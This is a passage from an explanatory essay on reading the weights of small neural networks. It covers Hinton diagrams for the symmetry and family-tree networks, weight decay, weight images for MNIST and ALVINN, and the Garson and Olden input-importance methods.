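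Telling a minimum from a saddle point requires calculating how the slope of the error changes in every direction. The point is a minimum if the error curves upwards in all directions, and a saddle if it curves upwards in some and downwards in others. The test is inconclusive where some directions are flat, as they are for duplicated units and very nearly are for saturated ones. Rounding adds to the difficulty because it makes a logistic unit's activity exactly 1 once its total input reaches about 17 in single precision, or about 37 in double precision, and the unit's incoming weights then receive no signal. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers point out that experiments with higher precision therefore find fewer "local minima".

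## Reading hidden units when the inputs have names

In Wejchert and Tesauro's symmetry task, some hidden units acquired the wrong signs early on, but when training succeeds, the solution is unusually easy to read. The network should output 1 for six-bit strings that read the same backwards. There are 8 of these among the 64 possible strings, because the first three bits determine the other three. No single bit helps to identify a symmetric string, since each bit is 1 in half of the symmetric strings and in half of the others.

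The two inputs of XOR are interchangeable, so it hardly matters which is which. In the symmetry task, a reader needs to know each input's position in the string. In another 1986 network, which answers questions about family trees, the inputs stand for named people, and Hinton could read several of the hidden units because of where he placed each name in the diagram.

### Three pairs of opposite weights

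Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a 6-2-1 network of logistic units on all 64 strings. After 1,425 sweeps, it had these weights from the inputs to the hidden units:

| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 | input 4 | input 5 | input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit 1 | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| hidden unit 2 | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

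Both hidden units have negative biases. The output unit has a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit.

In a Hinton diagram with w_max = 14.2, the squares in the first row are large white, small black, medium white, medium black, small white and large black. The medium squares cover half of their cells and the small ones a quarter. The right half of the row mirrors the left with the colours reversed. The second row has the same sizes as the first, but with black and white swapped.

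Because the weights come in opposite pairs, the inputs' total effect on hidden unit 1 is

14.2(x₁ − x₆) − 3.6(x₂ − x₅) + 7.2(x₃ − x₄)

Each bracket is 0 if the two bits match and 1 or −1 if they don't. A symmetric string makes all three brackets 0, so the negative biases keep both hidden units off and the positive bias keeps the output unit on.

The three sizes have to differ so that mismatches can't cancel. If all three pairs had weights of the same size, two mismatches in opposite directions could add up to 0, and the network would classify the string as symmetric. Weights in the ratio 1:2:3 would fail too, because 1 + 2 = 3. In the ratio 1:2:4, each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, so no combination of mismatches gives 0. If every mismatched string must produce a total of at least 1 in either direction, no other three weights have a smaller sum of squares than 1, 2 and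 4. That may be why training tends to reach this ratio from small random weights.

A mismatch can push the total either way. Hidden unit 1 comes on for half of the 56 asymmetric strings, and hidden unit 2, with its opposite weights, comes on for the other half. Taking both hidden biases as −1.1 gives these results:

| String | Inputs' effect on hidden unit 1 | Inputs' effect on hidden unit 2 | Hidden activities | Output |
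|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 100011 | 3.6 | −3.6 | 0.92 and 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 110100 | 3.4 | −3.5 | 0.91 and 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 000001 | −14.2 | 14.2 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.08 |

The third string is the hardest, because the mismatch in the outer pair only just outweighs those in the other two pairs. Even so, any shared hidden bias between about −2.4 and −0.6 would put all 64 outputs on the correct side of 0.5.

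A reader can see most of this without arithmetic. Equal squares of opposite colours mean that the unit compares two inputs. The three sizes keep differences in one pair from cancelling differences in another, and the second row, with its colours reversed, detects the differences that the first row misses. If someone shuffled the columns, the three pairs would still be easy to find by size, but only the labels would show that each pair occupies mirror-image positions in the string and that the network therefore detects symmetry.

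The colours also help catch a mistake in the original account. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote of an earlier run, which took 1,208 sweeps, that an active hidden unit will "turn on the output unit". But the connections in their figure have weights of −9.44, so an active hidden unit must turn the output off, as they correctly wrote in their later description of the symmetry network.

The weights in that earlier run are about 3, 6 and 13 from the outside in, but in the later run the outer pair has the largest weights and the second pair the smallest. The three pairs play the same role in the task, so all six ways of assigning the sizes work equally well.

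cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection* repeated the experiment with 30 seeds. Twenty runs solved the task, and 17 of those had the 1:2:4 ratio in some order. In the other three, one ratio between neighbouring sizes was 1.3 to 1.6 instead of 2. That can work as well. Weights in the ratio 2:3:6, for example, never cancel. Of the ten failures, four called every string asymmetric, which is correct for 56 of the 64, and six did slightly better. The weights in its example run are about half the size of the 1986 ones, with a largest pair of 7.5, but its inputs were −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, so a mismatch counts double.

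The pattern is therefore fairly reliable among successful runs. It is harder to read by eye if the diagram follows the square-root rule, as cybertronai's description again suggests, because a ratio of 1:2:4 would then look like 1:1.4:2.

### Units to spare

The symmetry network has just enough hidden units for its task. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Rumelhart and colleagues warn that hidden units are usually hard to interpret, especially when a network has more of them than it needs. The pattern of activity over all the hidden units is then typically what matters, and individual units may not mean anything by themselves.

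Their example is a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 3, each written as two bits. Two hidden units are enough, one for each carry, but the run they show has three. One unit comes on when neither number has its low-order bit on, and another when the sum is less than two. They describe the conditions for the third as "more complex" and refer the reader to a table of the hidden units' activities for all 16 pairs of numbers.

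That table lists the pairs in order of the first number and then the second. Sorting it by the sum shows that the third unit follows a simple rule. It is on for the ten pairs whose sum is less than four and off for the other six, so its activity is the opposite of the highest bit of the answer. The unit was as readable as the other two, but the people who had trained it missed the pattern because of the order of the rows.

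### Two families in matching rows

Hinton chose the order more carefully in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). He invented an English family and an Italian family, each with twelve people and the same structure. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married and have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife, Margaret, and Jennifer's husband, Charles, married into the family. The Italian family has Roberto in Christopher's place, Maria in Penelope's, and so on.

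The network receives a person and one of twelve relations, such as "father" or "niece", and should turn on the output unit for everyone who fits. Given Colin and "aunt", it should turn on the units for Margaret and Jennifer. Each of the two families has 52 questions with an answer, which makes 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them for 1,500 sweeps and kept four for testing.

The network has 24 input units for people and 12 for relations. The people units connect to six hidden units, and the relation units connect to another six. Both groups of six feed a layer of 12 units. That layer feeds six more units, which connect to the 24 outputs. These connections have 576 weights in total, but the diagram that made the network famous shows only the 144 from the people units to their six hidden units.

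These weights are easier to interpret than most because exactly one person unit is on at a time, so the total input to a hidden unit is just the weight from that person plus the bias. Each square shows how one person affects the unit, and the 24 squares together show how it responds to everyone. In the symmetry network, by contrast, the reader has to combine a square with its partner before it means much.

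The inputs don't encode what two people have in common. Christopher's input is no more similar to Penelope's than to Sophia's. Hinton chose this encoding to see whether training would produce useful features that were only implicit in the facts. To find such features in the weights, a reader has to know who the people are and arrange them accordingly.

Hinton drew each hidden unit's weights in two rows of twelve, with the English people on top and each person's Italian counterpart directly below. This gives the likely features distinct appearances:

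| Feature | How it would look |
|---|---|
| nationality | the top row differs from the bottom row |
| generation | the two squares in each column match, and the columns differ by age |
| branch of the family | the two squares in each column match, and the columns differ by side of the family |

Unit 1 mainly distinguishes the English from the Italians. Most of the other units respond in much the same way to an English person and their Italian counterpart. Unit 2 represents generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 represents the branch of the family.

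With both rows in alphabetical order, unit 1 would be just as easy to read, because the rows would still separate the nationalities. The other readings would be much harder. Andrew, a grandfather, would be above Alfonso, a grandson, and none of the twelve columns would contain a matching pair. A reader could still sort the squares by generation, but would first have to think of generation as a possibility.

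The labels are less certain than they look. In his 1989 survey, Hinton says that unit 4, rather than unit 6, encodes the branch of the family. One of the captions may be wrong, or both units may help to separate the branches. To avoid arguing about whether a unit really "means" old, Hinton suggests listing the people for whom it is active and asking whether that grouping helps to express the regularities in the facts.

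Grouping people by generation or nationality helps a network infer facts about their relatives. For example, the father of a middle-aged person is old, and the father of an Italian is Italian. Hinton calls such rules "micro-inferences". Each rule covers many facts, so a network that uses them needs fewer units than one that stores every fact separately.

None of the six person units encodes sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that every relation in the set fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt is always female, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. He found that one of the six relation units was devoted entirely to predicting the sex of the answer. If "spouse" had been among the relations, he argued, there would have been more pressure to encode the first person's sex, because it would have helped narrow down the answer. This kind of reading is useful because someone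 could test it by adding that relation and training the network again.

### What the held-out facts add

After training, all 100 training facts produced a correct output above 0.8 and every other output below 0.2. Hinton ran the procedure twice, starting from different random weights. On the four facts left out of training, the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as right if the correct output was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The UCI repository's record of the data, *Kinship* (Hinton, 1986), also reports seven correct answers out of eight, although it lists 500 training sweeps.

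A network that relied on direct links between the person asked about and the answer would do badly on this test, because in training that person had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one. The results therefore suggest that the network used something like the features in the diagram. Its near-mistakes are more specific evidence. In all four test cases that Hinton illustrates, the network slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if most of the units represent both people in nearly the same way.

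Eight answers are still very few. According to the UCI record, J. Ross Quinlan's FOIL, a program that learns logical rules, got 78 out of 80 answers right when he repeated the test 20 times. A network can also do well on the held-out facts without a separate unit for each feature, so good performance is stronger evidence that the network learned about generations than that unit 2 encodes them.

### Weight decay as an aid to reading

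Hinton used weight decay in this network to make the weights easier to interpret. After each weight update, he reduced every weight by 0.2 per cent. At this rate, a weight that does nothing to reduce the error halves about every 346 sweeps and shrinks to 5 per cent of its starting size after 1,500. The network reached negligible error in only 573 sweeps without decay, but training with decay ran longer, which gave such weights time to shrink.

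For the weights that remain, the pull towards zero and the push from the error eventually balance:

0.002 × |w| ≈ s × |∂E/∂w|

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to the weight, and s is the effective step size. For most of the training, Hinton used a step of 0.01 and carried over 90 per cent of each change into the next. This multiplies the effect of a constant slope by ten, so s is about 0.1 and |w| is about 50 times the size of the slope. A weight can stay at 5 only if shrinking it would raise the error at a rate of 0.1 per unit of weight, and a weight of 10 needs a slope twice as steep.

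This is what Hinton means when he says that the final size of a weight shows its usefulness. But the slope only describes the effect of shrinking the weight slightly. Removing the weight altogether could do much more damage than the slope suggests, or much less if other units can take over.

The weights also depend on how Hinton measured the error. He treated any output above 0.8 as good enough if it should be on, and any output below 0.2 as good enough if it should be off. Once an output passes its limit, training stops pushing it towards 1 or 0, and decay shrinks the weights until the output returns to the limit. The weights therefore tend to settle near the smallest size that keeps the outputs good enough.

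Decay has a side effect that can mislead a reader. Hinton reports that it sometimes makes two units develop very similar weights, each half as large as they would be if one unit did the job alone. The reason he gives is that

(w/2)² + (w/2)² < w²

so sharing makes the sum of squares smaller. If w is 4, one unit costs 16 and two units with weights of 2 cost 8. In the diagram, one large white square becomes two with half the area each. Someone who judges importance unit by unit would then underrate the feature, or count it as two features. The remedy is to look for rows with the same pattern and add them together. Rows with exactly opposite colours also deserve a look, since flipping one of them may produce a match.

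The inequality leaves out the units' outgoing weights. Suppose both units stay on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve. Halving the incoming weights halves the variation in each unit's activity, so both units need the full outgoing weight for the next layer to receive the same signal. With an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 2, the squared weights add up to 16 + 4 = 20 for one unit and 8 + 8 = 16 for two. With an outgoing weight of 4, the totals are 32 for one unit and 40 for two. Sharing lowers the total only if the incoming squares add up to more than twice the outgoing ones. That could easily happen for the person units, which each have 24 incoming weights and 12 outgoing ones, but it needn't. This may be why Hinton says "sometimes".

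### The same features in a different arrangement

cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task* reproduced the network in May 2026, with the same layers but several other changes. It used tanh for the hidden units, made the 24 outputs add up to 1 so that they could serve as probabilities, and measured the error by the probability given to the correct answers. It did not use weight decay. Its family tree is also slightly different, with Colin and Charlotte as the children of Arthur and Margaret, which yields 100 questions instead of 104. It trained on 96 and tested on four.

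Only six of ten seeds learned all the training facts. The others stalled with between 30 and 90 per cent correct. In the successful run that cybertronai examines, nationality, generation and branch all appear in the six person units, but no feature has a unit to itself:

| Feature | Units in Hinton's diagram | Units in cybertronai's run (numbered from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| nationality | 1 | 0, 1 and 4 |
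| generation | 2 | 2 and 3, with opposite signs |
| branch | 6 (or 4) | 1, 4 and 5 |

Units 1 and 4 carry both nationality and branch, so each looks like a puzzling mixture when read alone, even though the network has the information. cybertronai found the features by drawing the same activities three times, with the people coloured by nationality, by generation and by branch. This works well for features that someone has already thought of. cybertronai also looked for the directions in which the six activities vary most from person to person. The first separates the English from the Italians and the second separates the generations, and together they account for about 64 per cent of the variation. The pattern over all six units is therefore easier to interpret than the individual units, much as Rumelhart and colleagues had warned.

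Nothing in the task requires one feature per unit, because the next layer can add and subtract units as it likes. Here are two ways to represent nationality and branch with two units:

| | Nationality unit | Branch unit | Mixed unit A | Mixed unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Christopher's side | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| English, Andrew's side | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Italian, Roberto's side | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.4 |
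| Italian, Pierro's side | −1 | −1 | −1.4 | 0 |

Adding mixed units A and B gives nationality, and subtracting B from A gives branch. If the units operate on the nearly straight part of their activation curve, the rest of the network can use either version equally well. But in the Hinton diagram, unit A would look like a detector for Christopher's side of the English family that is strongly inhibited by Pierro's side of the Italian one.

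Weight decay penalises both versions equally, because in every row of the table the squares of the two clean values add up to 2, as do the squares of the two mixed values (allowing for rounding). Decay removes weights that do nothing, but it doesn't sort the useful ones into clean units. We therefore can't safely blame the spread-out features in the reproduction on the lack of decay. Hinton's argument implies that decay can spread a feature over two units, and two units shared generation in cybertronai's run, which had no decay.

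The number of spare units may matter more. Five on-off units have 32 possible patterns, enough to tell 24 people apart, and the family-tree network has six units that can also take intermediate values. The symmetry network has no spare units, and 17 of its 20 successful runs had the same structure. No comparable count exists for the family-tree network. Hinton tested two runs but published the diagram of only one, and cybertronai describes one run in detail.

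The test results also don't show which network learned more sensible features. cybertronai gives Hinton's score as two out of four and treats its own average of 1.9 as a match, but Hinton's paper reports scores of four and three. The scores aren't directly comparable either, because cybertronai's average includes the four seeds out of ten that never learned the training facts, while its standard for a correct answer is easier, requiring only that the highest output be a valid one.

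cybertronai found that logistic hidden units barely moved from their starting weights, and raised the possibility that Hinton changed the weights after every example. In his paper, Hinton reports changing them after each full sweep through the examples. He also gives the step sizes, the range of the starting weights (−0.3 to 0.3) and the rate of decay, so a closer reproduction should be possible. Training the original network from a few dozen seeds, with and without decay, would show how often a unit for nationality appears and whether decay makes it more common.

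## Reading networks trained on real data

The family-tree network has only one person unit on at a time. A photograph or a set of measurements turns on hundreds of inputs at once, so a single weight is much less informative. The inputs often also have different units of measurement and contain overlapping information. The first layer can still be easy to read if every input has a natural position, as the pixels of an image do.

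### Weights laid out as images

The standard first example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. A network with no hidden layer has 784 weights for each of its ten outputs. ml4a, an online course in machine learning for artists, shows each weight at the position of its pixel rather than in a row of 784 squares, which would be unreadable. The weights of the output for "0" look like a blurry 0, a light ring with a dark centre. Ink on the ring counts in favour of a 0, and ink in the centre counts against it.

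ml4a's pictures are heat maps rather than Hinton diagrams, with the lowest weight black and the highest white. This hides the signs. If the weights run from −1 to 3, a weight of zero is dark grey, and a reader could easily take it for a negative one. Squares on a grey background would avoid the problem.

Specks near the edges of such a picture can also be misleading, because they may have nothing to do with digits. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so if a pixel is blank in every training image, its weight keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it.

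The method works less well on photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, including planes, ships and cats, so each output has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 weights. ml4a's pictures of these weights are mostly blobs of colour. Planes and ships have blue edges, presumably from sky and water, but no visible wings or hulls. The network classified 37 per cent of the images correctly, compared with about 90 per cent for digits. It has only one set of weights for all cats, which can face either way and be almost any colour.

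When ml4a added ten hidden units to the digit network, the first-layer pictures stopped looking like digits. Some resembled half loops, diagonal strokes or holes. The output for "0" had high weights from hidden units that respond to ink around the rim and low weights from those that respond to ink in the middle, while the weights for "1" were nearly the reverse. The hidden units are still fairly readable, but only alongside the 100 weights in the second layer.

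Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, describe the same approach applied to AlexNet, an influential image classifier. Its first layer has 96 grids of weights. Each grid covers a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in red, green and blue, so it can be printed as a tiny colour picture. They warn that reading later layers this way may be misleading.

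### A network that steered a van

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau used weight maps to explain a network that steered a modified Chevrolet van. The network had 1,217 inputs: a 30 × 32 pixel camera image, an 8 × 32 image from a laser range finder, and one unit that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. It had 29 hidden units and 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the last indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the current image.

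That makes 36,627 weights, too many to read in one grid. Pomerleau drew one hidden unit at a time, showing its camera weights as one image, its range-finder weights as another, and its weights to the steering outputs as a strip.

He trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images for 40 sweeps. On new simulated images, it chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90 per cent of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second.

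One of the units he drew came from a network trained on roads of a single width. Its camera weights matched two light roads, one slightly to the left and the other in the centre or slightly to the right. Its weights to the steering outputs also formed two groups, for slight left and slight right turns. Obstacles at the sides of the range finder's view excited the unit, while obstacles in the middle, where the road would be, inhibited it. The reading is convincing because the three sets of weights are consistent with each other.

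In the network trained on roads of different widths, by contrast, the typical unit responded to the left edge of a dark road and supported a wide range of directions. The wide range makes sense because the position of one edge gives the centre of the road only if the width is known. Pomerleau expected such a unit to work with others that detected the right edge.

These are two units out of 58, chosen as typical, and Pomerleau printed sketches of the supposed roads beside the weights. Someone who looks at the sketches first will probably see the roads in the squares. The interpretation would be more persuasive if people who had not seen the sketches drew the same roads.

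The range-finder weights were small, and Pomerleau took this to mean that the range finder mattered less than the camera. He also fed the network a constant, obstacle-free range image and saw no noticeable loss in driving performance. This test was useful because many weights that look small in the diagram can add up to a large effect.

A later version of ALVINN was much easier to draw. Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* describes it as having 960 camera inputs, four hidden units and 30 outputs, which makes 961 × 4 + 5 × 30 = 3,994 weights including the biases. Four pictures, one per hidden unit, each with a strip of outgoing weights, would show everything except the output biases.

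### Sonar echoes

The inputs needn't form an image. In 1988 Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder or from a rock of roughly the same shape, and looked for features of the echo in the hidden units' weights. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes to the data set, lists 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock. Each echo consists of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, which give the energy in successive frequency bands.

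A hidden unit's incoming weights therefore form a row of 60 squares from low to high frequency, which can be read a bit like a spectrum. But the sonar pulse rises in pitch, so the higher bands were also measured later. If the white squares are all on the right, the unit may respond to high frequencies or to the late part of the echo, and a reader can't tell which from the weights.

Gorman and Sejnowski tried several sizes of hidden layer. In one set of experiments they divided the echoes at random into training and test sets. In another, they balanced the two sets so that both included echoes from all angles. The accuracies are averages over repeated runs:

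| Hidden units | Weights, without biases | Test accuracy, random division | Test accuracy, balanced division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 186 | 82.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 372 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 744 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 1,488 | 84.5% | 89.2% |

In Qian and Sejnowski's protein network, leaving out the hidden layer cost almost nothing. Here it costs up to 17 percentage points, so a diagram of the network without hidden units would explain a noticeably worse classifier. But a network with three hidden units comes within 3 points of the best one and has a quarter as many weights. Someone who wants to read the weights should probably use the three-unit network. (Three trained people got between 88 and 97 per cent right, though they may have heard details that the 60 numbers leave out.)

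Other researchers read networks trained on sound in similar ways. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) trained a network to distinguish noisy patterns resembling formants, the bands of strong frequencies in speech, and treated the hidden units as a set of filters. DeMetz and Brooks (1993) drew contour maps of the weights in networks trained on simulated acoustic signals to follow how the weights took on features of the signals during training.

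### Units of measurement

The columns of a typical table have different scales, unlike pixels or frequency bands. Suppose a network predicts whether a fish species lives at a site from the water's depth in metres and its temperature in degrees Celsius, and a hidden unit has a weight of 2 from depth. If depth is recorded in millimetres instead, the inputs are 1,000 times larger, so a weight of 0.002 has the same effect. The square for that weight has a thousandth of the original area, which is usually too small to see.

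The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean, m, and dividing by its standard deviation, s. If z = (x − m)/s, then

wx + b = (ws)z + (b + wm)

The new weight, ws, is the effect of a change of one standard deviation, and it is the same whether the depth was in metres or millimetres. Standardising can reverse a reading, as in this example with a hidden bias of −11:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Original weight | Standardised weight |
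|---|---|---|---|---|
| depth | 3 m | 0.5 m | 2 | 1 |
| temperature | 12 °C | 4 °C | 0.5 | 2 |

In the original diagram, the square for depth has four times the area of the square for temperature, but after standardising it has half the area. The bias becomes −11 + 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 1, so its square changes from black to white. Both colours are correct, because the unit is off when depth and temperature are both zero and on at an average site. No site in the data comes near zero on both, so a reader who starts with the biases, as with XOR, will usually want to know about the average site.

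This conversion is possible after training, but standardising the inputs beforehand is better because their scale also affects what the network learns. With depth in millimetres instead of metres, the signal that changes its weight is 1,000 times larger, so a learning rate that suits temperature may be far too high for depth. The scale also changes the effect of weight decay. A penalty on squared weights is a million times larger for a weight of 2 per metre than for the equivalent weight of 0.002 per millimetre.

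Standardised weights make rare inputs look unimportant. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of emails, and its input is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise. The input's standard deviation is about 0.1, and multiplying by it reduces a weight of 10 to about 1. The word has little effect on the average email but may determine how the network classifies the few that contain it.

### Inputs that share information

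Even with every input on the same scale, a large weight doesn't show that an input contains anything about the answer. Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about models that decode brain activity. Suppose there are two sensors. One picks up a signal, s, with some noise, n, and the other picks up only the noise:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

A unit with weights of 1 and −1 recovers the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Its Hinton diagram has a white square and a black square of the same size. The black square is for x₂, which is unrelated to s. Its weight is negative because subtracting x₂ removes the noise from x₁, not because the second sensor measures something opposed to the signal.

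Haufe and colleagues' solution converts the weights into what they call an activation pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* sets out the formula, which for a single output is

a = Σ_x w / var(ŝ)

Here w is the list of weights, ŝ is the weighted sum that they produce, and Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how closely each pair varies together. If s and n are independent and both have a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The calculation gives

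a₁ = (2 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 1
a₂ = (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0

and var(ŝ) is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). Drawn as squares, it has a white square for the first sensor and nothing for the second.

The pattern shows which inputs vary with the signal, while the weights show how the unit combines them, so the pattern is not a corrected version of the weights. Someone relying on the pattern might disconnect the second sensor, but with x₁ alone, the best possible weight is 0.5, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, half the variance of the signal.

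Several recent brain studies make this conversion before interpreting their models. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* predicts behaviour from the connections among 400 brain regions and maps the covariance between each connection and the predicted score. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which uses magnetic recordings of brain activity, warns that a decoder can give weight to places with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise. It also ignores the signs of the converted values, because they can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

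*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* studies models meant to tell which hand a person is imagining moving. The researchers convert the weights on the scalp electrodes into patterns and check whether these lie, as they should, over the part of the brain that controls movement.

The conversion is meant for linear models, but a hidden unit's total input is also a weighted sum, so one can draw each input's covariance with that total beside the unit's row of weights. If an input has a large square for its weight and almost none for its covariance, the unit may be using that input to cancel something in the others.

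Duplicate inputs cause a different problem. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all give the same total. Backpropagation changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so without weight decay the difference between them never changes, and which square is larger depends on the random seed. Weight decay gradually makes the weights equal. Real inputs are seldom exact copies, but neighbouring pixels or frequency bands can be nearly identical, so a patch of squares with the same colour is better evidence than any single square.

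For similar reasons, an input can be related to the answer even if its square is missing. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that can reach its best performance using only a few brain regions. The disease may also affect regions the classifier doesn't use.

### Following a weight into the next layer

Tzeng and Ma (*Opening the Black Box*, 2005) criticise an earlier visualisation tool for drawing first-layer weights without regard to the second layer, where a small weight can cancel the influence of a large first-layer weight. Suppose input A has a weight of 10 into a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is 0.1, and input B has a weight of 2 into a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is 5. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 1 for A and 10 for B, so B probably matters more, although A has the larger square in the grid of first-layer weights.

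For logistic units, even this flatters A. The hidden unit's activity can't change by more than 1, so A can't change the output unit's total by more than 0.1, however large its incoming weight is. The effect of a very small change in input i on the output's total is

Σ_j w_ij v_j y_j(1 − y_j)

where w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, v_j is that unit's outgoing weight and y_j is its activity. Path products ignore the factor y_j(1 − y_j), the same one that stalls backpropagation when a unit is fully on or off. They are a good guide if all the hidden units are near the middle of their curves.

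A network with 60 inputs and 12 hidden units has 720 path products for each output, so people usually want one number per input. The two best-known methods of calculating that number can give opposite answers.

### Garson's percentages and Olden's sums

G. David Garson published his method in 1991. It takes the absolute value of each path product and divides it by the total for the same hidden unit:

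r_ij = |w_ij v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj v_j|

It then adds up each input's shares over all the hidden units and converts the results to percentages:

importance of input i = Σ_j r_ij / Σ_k Σ_j r_kj

Because the method uses absolute values, it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, or whether two paths from the same input cancel out.

The formula, as Tzeng and Ma print it, also has a less obvious fault. The outgoing weight v_j appears in every term in the numerator and denominator of r_ij, so it cancels, leaving a share of |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|. A hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 0.001 therefore counts as much as one with an outgoing weight of 10, even though the method is meant to include the second layer. Multiplying each share by |v_j| before adding them up would restore the second layer's effect.

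Julian Olden and Donald Jackson, two ecologists, preferred in 2002 to keep the signs and simply add up the path products:

connection weight of input i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

Here is a small network, with standardised inputs, in which the two methods disagree:

| | input 1 | input 2 | outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| hidden unit 2 | 4 | −1 | −2 |

In both hidden units, input 1 has 4/5 of the absolute weight, so Garson's method gives it 80 per cent of the importance and input 2 the other 20 per cent. Olden and Jackson's method adds up the path products for each input. These are 8 and −8 for input 1, which add up to 0, and 2 and 2 for input 2, which add up to 4, so by this method only input 2 matters.

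Neither method uses the hidden biases, and the right answer depends on them. The table shows the hidden units' combined contribution to the output's total for two choices of bias:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Hidden biases 0 and 0 | Hidden biases 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

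With biases of 0, moving input 1 from 0 to 1 reduces the effect of input 2 from 0.92 to 0.08, so input 1 matters, even though 80 per cent looks absurd for an input that has no effect while input 2 is 0. With biases of 2 and −2, input 1 also has a strong effect of its own. Moving it away from 0 in either direction lowers the total by 1.29, more than any single-step change in input 2 from 0 does. The sum of its path products is still 0 because this effect has no overall direction.

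XOR shows the same weakness. In the network built from OR, NAND and AND, each input's path products are 1 and −1, so both inputs get a connection weight of 0. Garson's method correctly gives each input 50 per cent.

One way around this is to calculate the slope in the formula above for every case in the data. According to Tzeng and Ma, Ioannis Dimopoulos and colleagues did this in 1999 and added up the squares of the slopes. In the network with biases of 2 and −2, the slope for input 1 is −0.82 when that input is 1 and 0.82 when it is −1 (with input 2 at 0). These slopes average to 0, but their squares are both positive, so they don't cancel when added.

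### Which summary to trust

Even a worthless input gets a percentage or sum from a trained network, so Olden and Jackson added a randomisation test. They trained a network and recorded its path products and their sums. Then they shuffled the correct answers among the cases, which destroys any real relationship with the inputs, and trained again from the same starting weights. They repeated this many times and counted how often a shuffled run gave a value as extreme as the original. If none of 999 shuffled runs does, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

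The test is useful for weeding out small squares that look meaningful, but it doesn't solve the problem with the two sensors. The weight of −1 on the pure noise sensor would be near 0 in the shuffled runs, so it would count as significant under the test, which in a sense is correct.

*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) compared the available methods on simulated data, where each input's true importance was known. Rankings from summed path products had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods averaged between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's method, then the most popular in ecology, scored lowest.

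The simulation is good evidence against Garson's method but weaker evidence for summed path products. It set each input's importance by its correlation with the output, which measures how well a straight line fits. Summed path products do best on straight-line relationships, which hardly require hidden units. On XOR, where each input has zero correlation with the output, they would not identify either input as important.

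The R package NeuralNetTools still includes both methods. According to its help page, values from the second method, *olden*, should be compared only within a single model, by sign and relative size. This is sensible, since training a network for longer can increase the sums. Rankings within a model can also change from one seed to the next, especially when inputs overlap, so it is worth calculating them for several runs. In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) randomised the inputs one at a time instead of reading the weights.

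### Weighting the connections by the data

Tzeng and Ma argued that judging a network's weights requires looking at the data that pass through them. They trained networks to pick out parts of a head in a brain scan, a three-dimensional image made of small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, the 11 inputs were its brightness, how sharply the brightness changes there, the brightness of its six neighbours and its three coordinates.

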